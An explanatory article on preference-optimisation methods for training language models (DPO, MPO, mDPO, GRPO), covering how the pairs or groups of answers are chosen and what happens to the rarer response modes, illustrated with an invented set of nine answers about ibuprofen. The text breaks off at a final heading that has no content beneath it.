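# Training language models on more than their best and worst answers: multi-preference optimisation, semantic clustering and the responses that are missed

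## How does a language model learn from ranked answers, and what is a response mode?

Preference optimisation is a late stage in the training of large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. By this stage, the model can already write fluently and follow instructions. Developers have it write several answers to the same question, rank them by quality, and adjust the model to make the better answers more probable and the worse ones less probable. The common method keeps only the best and worst answers to each question. Several research groups have tried to improve on this by using a larger or more varied selection. One of the resulting papers, *AMPO* (Active Multi-Preference Optimization; Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2025), proposed grouping the answers by meaning and picking training examples from every group.

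Whether that helps depends on what else the model might have answered. Suppose a person asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with blood-pressure medicine. Over repeated runs, the same model may give a careful warning, make vague remarks about painkillers, fluently answer "yes" without mentioning the interaction between the two drugs, or ask which medicine the person takes. A ranking by quality alone does not show that these are different kinds of answer.

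### From a prompt to a training signal

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a random draw picks one. The probability of a whole answer $y$, made of tokens $t_1, t_2, \dots$, to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_i \pi_\theta(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

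The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call $\pi_\theta$ the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning (training by reward). It is a probability distribution over all the answers the model could write to a prompt. Adjusting $\theta$ changes these probabilities, and since they add up to 1 for each prompt, making some answers more likely makes others less likely.

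Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the older way of doing this, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers start by fine-tuning a model on good example answers. They then sample pairs of answers from it, and people mark which answer of each pair they prefer. From these choices the developers fit a *reward model*, a second network that gives any answer a numerical score $r(x,y)$ meant to predict human preference. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

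$$P(y_a \succ y_b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_a) - r(x,y_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, a person is equally likely to prefer either one, and an answer that leads by 2 has about an 88% chance of being preferred. In the last phase, reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximise its average score minus a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and because the policy could otherwise collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

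Newer pipelines often use a reward model to do the ranking as well. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) drew five answers per prompt from the model they were about to train, scored them with an automatic ranker, and kept the highest-scored answer as the winner and the lowest-scored as the loser. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, call using this *best-versus-worst pair* the commonly used approach. Drawing the training answers from the model being trained is called *on-policy sampling*. Its advantage is that the feedback concerns things that model is prone to write. Strictly, sampling stays on-policy only if the developers draw fresh answers after each update. Meng and colleagues drew theirs once, at the start, so they describe their setup only as closer to on-policy.

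### The DPO loss

Direct Preference Optimisation, or DPO, is the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced to get rid of the reinforcement-learning phase. Their starting point is a known result: for any reward $r$, the policy that best trades reward against drift is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy (a frozen copy of the model from before preference training), $\beta$ sets the price of drifting from it, and $Z(x)$ rescales everything so that the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ cheaply, because it sums over every possible answer. But the equation also works in reverse:

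$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the *difference* between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ term cancels. What remains is a loss, a number that training tries to make small, written in terms of the policy alone. With $m_\theta(x,y)$ as shorthand for the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$, it is

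$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l) \in \mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\big(\beta \log m_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta \log m_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

Piece by piece:

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the training set and $|\mathcal{D}|$ the number of examples in it, so the loss is an average over examples.
- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer (the winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser).
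- $m_\theta(x,y_w)$ is the factor by which training has so far multiplied the winner's probability, and $m_\theta(x,y_l)$ is the same factor for the loser.
- $\beta$ scales the gap between the logarithms of the two factors, and $\sigma$ turns the gap into a probability that the winner beats the loser.

Before the first update, both factors equal 1, the gap is 0, and the loss for any pair is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.693$. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the gap becomes $0.1 \times (\log 2 + \log 2) \approx 0.139$ and the loss falls to about 0.626. Each update pushes the probability of $y_w$ up and that of $y_l$ down, and pushes harder on pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

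The loss depends only on the gap, though, and the gap can widen while both probabilities fall, as long as the loser's falls faster. The winner doesn't have to end up more probable than the loser, either. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO, the winner had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of their training pairs. So "raises the good answer and lowers the bad one" fairly describes the push on each answer, but is less reliable as a guide to their final probabilities.

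Each term in the average contains one winner and one loser. If a developer samples nine answers to a prompt and keeps only the best and the worst, the other seven are not in the formula. *Multi-Preference Optimization* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on losses that compare whole sets of answers, treats DPO as the special case in which each set holds a single answer.

### When two answers count as the same kind

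Studying what happens to the other seven answers requires a way to tell which of them are similar. Exact wording doesn't help, because any particular two-hundred-word answer, good or bad, has a tiny probability.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, deal with this by adding up. If a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5 and "It's Paris" with probability 0.4, it gives the meaning *Paris* with probability 0.9. In general, for a group $c$ of answers that belong together,

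$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{y \in c} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

A *response mode* is such a group, defined a little more loosely. It consists of answers to one prompt that share a meaning, an approach or a fault, and that the model gives with some probability. Unlike a mode in statistics, it need not be a peak of a distribution. A *minority mode* is a response mode that the model produces rarely. The definition doesn't depend on quality, so a minority mode may be an unusual insight or mistake.

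The hard part is deciding which answers belong together. Kuhn and colleagues count two answers as equivalent if each implies the other in the context of the question, and use a small language model to judge this. The model's judgements matched their own labels in 92.7% and 95.5% of cases on two question-answering datasets, where many answers are short. Longer answers are harder to judge this way. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives examples in which two correct explanations fail the test only because they order or phrase the same facts differently, and recommends a graded measure instead.

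That measure relies on an *embedding*, a vector (a list of numbers) that a separate encoder network computes from a text, so that texts of similar meaning should lie close together. A computer can then treat nearby points as the same kind of answer and group them quickly. The selection method in *DIVE* (2025), for instance, embeds a model's sampled answers and discards the extreme outliers before choosing a varied set to train on. It discards them because they may be junk, but an excellent answer of a kind the model seldom gives also lies far from the rest, and distance alone cannot distinguish the two.

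Embeddings don't always work as that definition says they should. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) warn in *NoveltyBench* that embedding similarity can overstate the difference between paraphrases and miss important differences in meaning. The second error is more dangerous in advice on medicines, where a single missing sentence may make an answer unsafe. They count two answers as different if a user who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other. Even a classifier they trained to make this judgement agreed with human labels on only 79 of 100 test pairs. Any grouping of answers is therefore an estimate of the response modes, and can sometimes be a poor one.

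Zhang and colleagues used that classifier to count the distinct answers in ten samples from each of 20 models released in 2024 and early 2025. They chose prompts that people would answer in many different ways. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.76. The small Llama 3.2 1B averaged 6.74 but scored below GPT-4o on a measure that combines variety with quality, so much of its variety was of little use.

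A model that gives few distinct answers in ten draws may still be able to give others. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, had 16 openly available models write 1.1 million poems. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Every model also rhymed thousands of different words, but the most frequent 1% of its rhyming pairs made up between 31% and 50% of its rhymes. These figures do not measure response modes, because words and rhymes are not meanings, but they make it plausible that a model can write a few things very often and many others rarely.

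### Nine answers about ibuprofen

The ibuprofen question is a convenient test case because the best reply depends on a detail the person has left out. The NHS's *Cautions with other medicines* advises people who take medicine for high blood pressure to tell a doctor before starting ibuprofen. How much ibuprofen affects blood pressure seems to vary with the medicine they take. In *Comparative effects of non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs) on blood pressure*, patients on the family of painkillers that includes ibuprofen had systolic pressure (the upper reading) 2 mmHg higher than patients on paracetamol, and the difference was 6 mmHg among those who took a beta-blocker. *The effects of lumiracoxib 100 mg once daily vs. ibuprofen 600 mg*, a retrospective analysis of trial data, found the widest gaps between high-dose ibuprofen and another anti-inflammatory drug, about 8 mmHg, in patients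 on ACE inhibitors or angiotensin receptor blockers. The two studies make different comparisons and find the largest differences with different classes of medicine, but both give a reason to ask first which medicine the person takes.

Suppose a model produces the nine answers below, whose positions and rewards are invented. A real embedding has hundreds of dimensions, but this one has only one, so each answer is a point on a line and readers can check the distances by subtraction.

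| Answer | What it does | Position | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | Careful and correct | 0.0 | 0.90 |
| y2 | Careful and correct, in other words | 0.1 | 0.80 |
| y3 | Useless | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| y4 | Useless | 1.1 | 0.12 |
| y5 | Useless | 1.2 | 0.15 |
| y6 | Useless | 1.3 | 0.18 |
| y7 | Fluent, but omits the interaction | 2.2 | 0.45 |
| y8 | Fluent, but omits the interaction | 2.3 | 0.50 |
| y9 | Good in a different way: first asks which medicine | 3.2 | 0.75 |

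The four response modes are easy to see because neighbours within a group are 0.1 apart and the groups are 0.9 apart. Real data are seldom this clear. Position doesn't indicate quality; y9 is far from y1 because it takes a different approach. The rewards are a reward model's estimates of human preference. y7 and y8 have middling scores, as one might expect when smooth prose hides a dangerous omission. The best-versus-worst pair is y1 and y3.

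### Suppressing bad modes and keeping good ones

People who want training to "capture more modes" may mean either of two things, and the table shows how much they differ. One is finding the bad modes in order to suppress them. A developer with this aim worries about y7 and y8, which are neither the worst answers nor obviously wrong, and wants them among the *negatives*, the answers whose probability the loss pushes down.

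The other aim is to find the good modes in order to keep them. A good answer such as y9 can become less likely relative to a better one even if nobody judges it bad. Under the formula for the best policy above, the odds of y1 against y9 grow by a factor of $\exp((0.90-0.75)/\beta)$, which is about 4.5 when $\beta = 0.1$ and about 20 when $\beta = 0.05$, even though a person might not notice the difference in score. If the two rewards were equal, the formula would only preserve the reference model's odds, so a rare good mode would stay rare. Lanchantin and colleagues object to this and want all high-reward answers to have similar probabilities. Their method picks an unusual answer of sufficient quality as the winner, whereas the common recipe picks the top scorer.

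A method can serve one of these aims and do nothing for the other, or even harm it. In the abstract of the AMPO paper, Gupta and colleagues write that their selection identifies, besides the best and worst answers, "subtle, underexplored modes crucial for robust alignment". ("Alignment" here means bringing a model's behaviour into line with human preferences.) That phrase could describe y9 as well as y7 and y8. In the body of the paper, they are more specific. They compare the space of answers to a group of islands and warn that attention to the highest and lowest can miss islands in between with "subtle failure modes or moderate-quality answers". Their algorithm then promotes only the top-scoring answer and uses the answers it selects for variety as negatives, so in practice it suppresses the underexplored modes mentioned in the abstract.

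## What does training on only the best and the worst answer leave out?

The nine sampled answers to the ibuprofen question can form 36 pairs, and the best-versus-worst practice keeps only one of them, y1 against y3. Much of its appeal is that it saves memory. Updating a model's parameters takes far more memory than generating or scoring text, and using one pair per prompt limits the update to two answers, however many the developer sampled. But every answer still has to be scored to find the best and the worst. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collect answers from 30 models and count 30 judgements per prompt for the best-versus-worst pair, against two for a random pair. The extra judgements cost far more if doctors make them than if a reward model does.

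The wide reward gap also makes the label reliable. Suppose each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the true quality of two answers differs by 0.15, the recorded difference between y1 and y9, the scores will rank them in the wrong order about 14% of the time. With a difference of 0.8, as between y1 and y3, this almost never happens.

The DPO loss uses the order of the two answers but not their reward scores, so a wider reward gap doesn't by itself make the model learn more from a pair. The gap affects only which two answers enter the loss. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) gives an extreme example with two pairs. In the first, the winner's reward is higher by 10, and the model assigns the correct order a probability of about 50%. In the second, the rewards barely differ, and the model assigns the correct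 order a probability of only 8%. DPO weights each pair by the model's error, which is about 0.5 for the first and 0.92 for the second, so the pair with the trivial difference gets nearly twice the weight.

### What happens to the other seven answers

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that a DPO update doesn't change the probability of good answers that never appear in a training pair. This can't be literally true of a neural network, because all its answers depend on the same parameters. The weaker claim that the update doesn't directly raise or lower the probability of these answers does hold. Their probability can still change as the model generalises from the pair.

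The side effects are probably welcome for some of the seven. y2 should become more likely along with y1, and y4, y5 and y6 should become less likely along with y3. The problem is y7 and y8, the fluent answers that omit the drug interaction. They share a confident tone and well-formed prose with y1, and very little with y3. A model that learns from y1 and y3 to prefer informed prose to vague remarks may well give y7 more often.

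Even without that lesson, training that makes the useless answers less likely must make other answers more likely. Suppose the model gives useless answers 40% of the time and answers with the omission 20% of the time. If training cuts the useless answers to 10% and keeps the proportions among the rest the same, the rest grow from 60% to 90%. The policy has improved by the reward model's standard, but the dangerous answers with the omission have also risen from 20% to 30%.

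Training on more of the lowest-scored answers wouldn't solve this, since the four lowest scores in the table all belong to the useless mode. Gupta and colleagues make the same objection to the simplest variant of their method, which rejects the $k$ lowest-scored answers and so can miss faulty modes that score slightly better.

Training on all nine answers might not help either. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method popular for mathematics and code, gives each answer an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. It then makes each answer more or less likely in proportion to its advantage. The nine rewards have a mean of 0.439 and a standard deviation of 0.300, so the advantages are 1.54 for y1, −1.13 for y3, 0.04 for y7 and 0.20 for y8. GRPO would therefore make y7 and y8, the two dangerous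 answers, slightly more likely. The problem starts with the single score, which puts a serious omission in the middle of the range before anybody chooses a pair.

One response is to keep the best-versus-worst pair but change how the answers are scored. *MINT* (2026) scores every answer on two objectives and ranks the answers by the lower of the two scores. If y7 scored 0.85 for fluency and 0.05 for completeness, and y3 scored 0.10 for both, y7 would become the rejected answer. But a developer has to think of scoring completeness separately, and one who already knows that answers are incomplete has solved most of the problem.

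### Rare faults and lucky scores

The worst answer in a pool is worse than most of what the model writes, and increasingly so as the pool grows. On average, only $1/(N+1)$ of the model's answers would score below the worst of $N$. That is 17% for a pool of five and 0.5% for a pool of 200. With a big pool, then, the rejected answer tends to show a fault that users seldom meet, and the training pair does little about the faults they meet every day. (Pushing down answers that are already improbable can also do damage of its own, which belongs with the mathematics of the loss.)

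A made-up case shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a model gives a good answer 78% of the time, a fluent answer with a serious omission 20% of the time and gibberish 2% of the time, and that the reward model scores them in that order. The omission becomes the rejected answer only if the pool contains at least one such answer and no gibberish, which has probability

$$0.98^N - 0.78^N$$

This is 62% for a pool of five answers and 66% for a pool of 20, but it falls to 30% at 60 and 2% at 200, so sampling many more answers leaves the model's main fault almost absent from the training data.

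Scoring errors also collect at the extremes. Imagine $N$ equally good answers whose scores differ only by random, normally distributed error. The highest score will belong to whichever answer had the luckiest error, and its expected size grows with the pool:

| Answers in the pool | Expected error of the top score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 200 | 2.75 |

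Scoring error makes the highest score too high and the lowest too low by the same amount. If the standard deviation of the error is 0.1, the highest and lowest scores of 200 identical answers will differ by about 0.55.

In real pools, quality varies as well. If true quality and error are normally distributed with equal standard deviations, half of the top-scoring answer's lead over the average is error, whatever the size of the pool. The top-scoring answer of 200 is still better, on average, than the top-scoring answer of five, though its score overstates its quality. So ordinary noise doesn't imply that larger pools make worse training data.

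Systematic errors are more worrying. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an abstract example of choosing a "treatment", meaning any intervention, in which a predictive model is accurate and well calibrated on past data, yet the treatment with the highest predicted benefit has none. The model's errors occur where data are sparse, and choosing the highest prediction selects a treatment from that region. A reward model has a similar problem with answers unlike any in its training data. It may give a low score to a good answer in an unusual format, and a larger pool of answers is more likely to contain one.

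### Experiments on which answer to reject

Developers have sometimes rejected a random answer instead of the worst one. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained a widely noticed small chat model on UltraFeedback, a collection of 64,000 prompts, each with four answers rated by GPT-4. They kept the top-rated answer as the winner and drew the loser at random from the other three, to encourage diversity and make the task harder for the model. In the ibuprofen table, this rule would reject y7 or y8 in a quarter of cases, and the good answers y2 or y9 just as often.

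Pan and colleagues tested how the choice of answer pairs affects DPO. They took an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had not yet had preference training, used a reward model to rank five answers to each prompt, and ran DPO on different pairings of those answers. Their main measure was AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares the trained model's answers to 805 questions with those of a baseline model. The "length-controlled" win rate corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers. Before DPO, the model's win rate was 12.7%.

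Training on UltraFeedback prompts with the best answer as the winner and the worst as the loser gave a win rate of 36.5%. Using progressively better answers as the loser gave 34.5%, 34.2% and 33.6%. The choice of winner mattered much more. With the worst answer as the loser, changing the winner from the second-worst answer to the best raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. These figures are averages of three runs. On a smaller set of prompts, using the worst answer as the loser again gave the highest win rate, by a little over one point, but results on other benchmarks were mixed.

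Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the rejected answer has a limited effect. They also cite earlier experiments by Khaki and others in which rejecting the worst answer and rejecting a random one worked about equally well, with a slight difference on AlpacaEval in favour of the conventional pair of best and worst answers. These findings weaken the case that the choice of rejected answers is the key to better alignment.

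Their pools were small, however. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled up to 400 answers per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored them with a reward model and trained on the best-versus-worst pair. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 45.2% with five samples, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. The training loss reached its lower bound over the same range, so the model was separating the pairs more easily without writing better answers.

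To find better pairs, Xiao and colleagues treated the scores for each prompt as a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. They picked out the lowest- and highest-scored answers and those closest to five points in between: $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu+\sigma$ and $\mu+2\sigma$. Seven answers make 21 pairs, and training each of four models on each kind of pair gave 84 trained models. Pairing $\mu+2\sigma$ with $\mu-2\sigma$ was usually the best choice. A follow-up with 400 samples per prompt shows the pattern clearly. Here the winner is always the highest-scored answer:

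| Rejected answer | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest of 400 | 42.0% |
| Closest to $\mu-2\sigma$ | 49.1% |
| Closest to $\mu-\sigma$ | 48.3% |
| Closest to $\mu$ | 48.2% |
| Closest to $\mu+\sigma$ | 42.3% |
| Closest to $\mu+2\sigma$ | 28.4% |

Xiao and colleagues' results seem to support a looser rule than the one they stress, which is to take the loser from $\mu-2\sigma$. The three middle choices are within a point of one another, which is too little to separate them on one training run each. Win rate drops when the loser is either the very worst answer or nearly as good as the winner. The ibuprofen answer closest to the mean score is y7, so a developer who used the average answer as the loser would train the model against it, apparently with little loss in win rate. In another pool, the average answer might have nothing wrong with it.

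The recipe they finally recommend is also less exact than $\mu-2\sigma$. It takes the highest-scored of all $n$ answers as the winner and the lowest-scored of five random ones as the loser. They call the lowest of five a good stand-in for $\mu-2\sigma$ in small samples, but if scores are normally distributed, it lies on average only $1.16\sigma$ below the mean. All four models still improved as $n$ rose from 5 to 200, although one dropped slightly between 100 and 200. This fits well with Pan and colleagues' findings, because a larger pool now improves the winner without making the loser worse.

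Why does the very worst answer make a poor loser? Xiao and colleagues offer an argument from extreme-value theory. For large $n$, the expected gap between the highest and the lowest score is roughly

$$2\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$$

They put this gap into the DPO loss and conclude that the loss flattens out, so the model has little left to learn except the quirks of outliers. This is a slip, because the gap in the formula is between scores from the reward model, whereas the gap in the DPO loss is between the policy's own log-probability ratios and starts at zero for every pair. The formula can't explain the decline by itself. Rarity is another possible explanation. In the gibberish example, the chance that training targets the common fault also rises slightly between 5 and 20 samples and then collapses, but those percentages were invented, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

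### The case for the extremes

An answer in the middle of one pool may be the best in the next. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analyse what a reward model learns from such pairs, and their results are partly reassuring. Let $F(y)$ be the share of the model's answers that score no higher than $y$. In the case they can solve exactly, the best answer comes from one pool of $N$ and the worst from another. If no single answer has much probability, their formula for the learned reward simplifies to

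$$r(y) = (N-1)\,\log\frac{F(y)}{1-F(y)} + \text{constant}$$

This increases with $F(y)$ over its whole range, so with unlimited data, the learned reward ranks every answer correctly, including those in the middle. When both answers come from the same pool, as in practice, the result gets closer to this as $N$ grows. The theory is about reward models, but it is at least relevant to DPO, which uses the same Bradley–Terry loss with the policy's log-probability ratios as the scores.

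With limited real data, a larger pool has two opposite effects. It widens the learned gaps between answers. The gap between an answer at the 50th percentile and one at the 60th is 1.6 for pools of five and 7.7 for pools of 20. A larger pool also makes direct evidence about middling answers scarce. A median answer in a pool of five has a 12.5% chance of being the best or the worst and so entering a pair. The chance falls to 0.8% in a pool of nine and about one in 260,000 in a pool of 20. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend larger pools when preference labels are scarce and smaller ones when labels are plentiful.

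Developers of newer methods still like wide gaps, though they often add some randomness or a limit:

- Melikidze and colleagues estimate how uncertain each predicted score is, draw one plausible score per answer from that range, and send the answers with the highest and lowest draws to a judge. They report that this and a related method beat the older selection rules they tested, and matched or exceeded earlier results with as little as a sixth of the annotated data.
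- *Ada-RS* (2026) accepts a pair with a probability that falls exponentially as its reward gap gets narrower than the widest available. With a scale setting of 0.2, the method would always accept y1 against y3, and would accept y1 against y7 about 17% of the time.
- *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), which concerns models that handle images, keeps the four widest-gap pairs per instruction. The rejected answer must have a definite flaw, and no answer may appear more than twice.

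The clearest experimental support comes from Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (a "rollout" is a sampled answer in reinforcement learning). To speed up GRPO, they propose generating many answers and training on only a few, chosen so that their rewards have the largest variance. They prove that this subset always consists of some number of the highest-reward answers and some number of the lowest.

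If all but one of the chosen rewards are held fixed, the variance is a U-shaped function of the remaining reward, with its minimum at the average of the others. Replacing a chosen answer in the middle with one further from that average on the same side therefore increases the variance. For example, y1, y2, y3 and y7 have a reward variance of 0.099. Replacing y7 with y4 raises it to 0.138, the maximum for any four of the nine answers. For a subset of two, the variance is highest for the best and worst answers.

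Xu and colleagues tested this rule on two sets of mathematics problems and one of chemistry questions, with models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. In all six set-ups, models trained with the rule reached the peak accuracy of ordinary GRPO at least 1.7 times faster. In the two larger set-ups, ordinary GRPO trained on all 512 answers per prompt, while their version used 128 from the extremes. Leaving out the rest, including the whole middle, saved time and didn't hurt accuracy.

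They also compared ways of choosing the subset, using one small model on school mathematics problems. Maximum variance beat random selection and taking only the highest-reward answers, which gives the model no negative feedback. It also beat taking answers at evenly spaced ranks from bottom to top. This last result is the most relevant, because even spacing is the obvious way to cover the middle when only scores are available.

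Other researchers have since developed the idea. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) saves answers with large positive or negative advantages and trains on them again. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) uses variance to choose prompts rather than answers. It proves that when rewards are either +1 or −1, the size of the GRPO update can't exceed a constant times the standard deviation of the rewards. A prompt whose answers all get the same reward therefore produces no update, but a wide spread of rewards doesn't guarantee a useful one.

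### Why a mathematics reward is different

These results don't carry straight over to the ibuprofen question. The reward used by Xu and colleagues gives one point for a correct final answer, one for the right format and up to one more for placing the required tags, all checked by a program. An answer with a top score is rarely a wrong answer that was scored too high by chance, so choosing the extremes doesn't collect mistakes as it can with a learned preference score.

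The middle of the scale also means something different in mathematics. A fluent derivation with one dropped minus sign is the mathematical counterpart of y7, but it gets no point for correctness because its final answer is wrong, and its score stays above the very bottom mostly because of formatting. A learned preference score, however, can give a fluent answer with a dangerous omission a middling 0.45. In that case, training on only the best and worst answers leaves out the ones a developer should worry about. Xu and colleagues warn that open-ended dialogue may behave differently, and suggest that future selection rules could also use the similarity between answers.

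The evidence from chat is thinner. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chat models in commercial use, describes a live test of two models that started from the same checkpoint and training data. One was then trained with an online form of DPO and the other with GRPO, and the GRPO model did 1.52% better on a measure of user engagement. The report suggests that GRPO probably won because it uses the scores of all the sampled answers. That may be right, but the two losses also differ in other ways, and an engaging answer isn't necessarily correct.

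## How does a loss learn from many good and bad answers at once?

The DPO loss compares one preferred answer with one rejected answer, so training on more than two of the nine ibuprofen answers at once requires a different loss. Gupta and colleagues' Multi-Preference Optimization (MPO) compares a set of preferred answers with a set of rejected ones. The details of the formula strongly affect whether training makes the unusual good answer (y9) more likely and the dangerous ones (y7 and y8) less likely.

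### From a pair to two sets

MPO models a preference as a random draw. Each answer has a *strength*, which is the factor by which training has so far multiplied its probability, raised to the power $\beta$:

$$u(y) = m_\theta(x,y)^{\beta}$$

Put all the preferred and rejected answers to a prompt in one pool and draw one at random, with chances proportional to strength. If the preferred set $Y^+$ has total strength $A$ and the rejected set $Y^-$ has total strength $B$, the draw gives a preferred answer with probability $A/(A+B)$. Training tries to make this probability large, so the loss for one prompt is

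$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MPO}} = -\log \frac{A}{A+B}, \qquad A = \sum_{y \in Y^+} u(y), \quad B = \sum_{y \in Y^-} u(y)$$

With one answer on each side, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $u(y_w)$ turns it into

$$\frac{1}{1 + u(y_l)/u(y_w)} = \sigma\big(\beta \log m_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta \log m_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

which is the probability in the DPO loss. Before the first update, every strength is 1, even for an answer the model hardly ever gives.

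The only labels MPO needs are a division of the answers into two sets. Gupta and colleagues consider this an advantage over methods that need accurate reward values or a full ranking. But somebody has to divide the answers, and neither of their two ways to do it works well on the ibuprofen question.

When they sample answers from the model itself, they draw five and keep the top two and the bottom two. Applied to the nine answers, this rule would set y1 and y2 against y3 and y4, and leave out y7, y8 and y9, as the best-versus-worst pair does. When they use a dataset with ready-made scores, they split the answers at the mean. This has the same problem as GRPO, because y7 (0.45) and y8 (0.50) are above the mean of 0.439 and so go into the preferred set.

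The second rule also depends on the answers' scores, not just their order. If the reward model gave y1, y2 and y9 an extra 0.1 each, the ranking would stay the same, but the mean would rise to 0.472 and y7 would move to the rejected set. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that a badly calibrated reward model can produce a bad split.

### Why one good answer can be enough

The MPO loss depends on the preferred answers only through their total strength, $A$. Three preferred answers with strengths 8, 1 and 1 therefore give the same loss as three with strengths 10, 0 and 0, or 3.33 each. A model could stop giving y9 without raising the loss, provided that y1's strength rose by as much as y9's fell.

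The gradients show which way training tends to go. For a preferred answer $i$, the slope of the loss with respect to the log-strength, $\log u_i$, is

$$\frac{u_i}{A+B} - \frac{u_i}{A} = -\frac{B}{A+B}\cdot\frac{u_i}{A}$$

A negative gradient means training raises the answer's strength. The first factor on the right sets the total push on the preferred set, and the second divides it among the answers in proportion to their strength. Suppose the preferred answers have strengths of 8, 1 and 1, and ten rejected answers have a strength of 1 each. The gradients on the preferred answers are then −0.40, −0.05 and −0.05, so the answer that is already strongest gets the largest push.

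Other ways of combining the same answers give very different results:

| How the loss combines the preferred answers | Gradient on the answer with strength 8 | Gradient on each answer with strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum inside the logarithm (MPO) | −0.40 | −0.05 |
| Average of separate logarithms, each answer against the whole pool | +0.07 | −0.28 |
| Average of separate logarithms, each answer against the rejected ones only | −0.19 | −0.30 |
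| Average of the log-strengths, then one comparison | −0.11 | −0.11 |

The second row averages $-\log\big(u_i/(A+B)\big)$ over the three preferred answers. The gradient for preferred answer $i$ is $u_i/(A+B) - 1/3$. The dominant answer has 40% of the pool's strength, more than a third, so training pushes it down and the two rarer answers up.

Image researchers faced the same choice earlier. *UniCLIP* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) trained a model to match pictures with captions, where one picture may have several correct matches. It showed that with the sum inside the logarithm, easy matches leave hard ones with too little gradient, and that with the average over the whole pool, hard matches can drive easy ones down. Its solution was the loss in the third row, which compares each correct match with the wrong ones separately. All three preferred answers then gain, and the weaker ones gain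 more.

The last row shows mDPO, which Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*. It replaces the winner's and loser's log-strengths in the DPO loss with the average log-strengths of a preferred group and a rejected group. Every member of a group gets an equal push. An average of logarithms falls without limit if any one strength approaches zero, so mDPO, unlike MPO, heavily penalises losing a preferred answer. It still doesn't even out the strengths within a group, since 8, 1 and 1 have the same average logarithm as 2, 2 and 2.

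Unlike Gupta and colleagues, Wang and colleagues wanted to train for properties that no single answer has. If a person asks for a random digit, 3 is no better than 5, but a group of ten answers that includes every digit is better than a group with six 7s and four 3s. The digit 7 makes up a tenth of the preferred group and six tenths of the rejected group, so their method, mDPO, on balance pushes its probability down. It pushes up the probability of 5, which appears only in the preferred group. The labels also differ from those Gupta and colleagues need, because the developer has to say which group is better as a whole but doesn't need to grade each answer.

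The practical effect of MPO's preference for the leading answer depends on $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a 200-token answer reaches a strength of 8 when training makes each of its tokens about 11% more probable on average. With $\beta = 0.01$, the value Gupta and colleagues list for their experiments, each token would have to become 2.8 times as probable, which is impossible for any token that already has a probability above about 0.36. Strengths in their experiments probably stayed much closer together than 8 to 1, which would have made the pushes much closer to equal. The example therefore describes a real property of the loss but is weak evidence that their trained models lost good modes.

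### Where the probability goes

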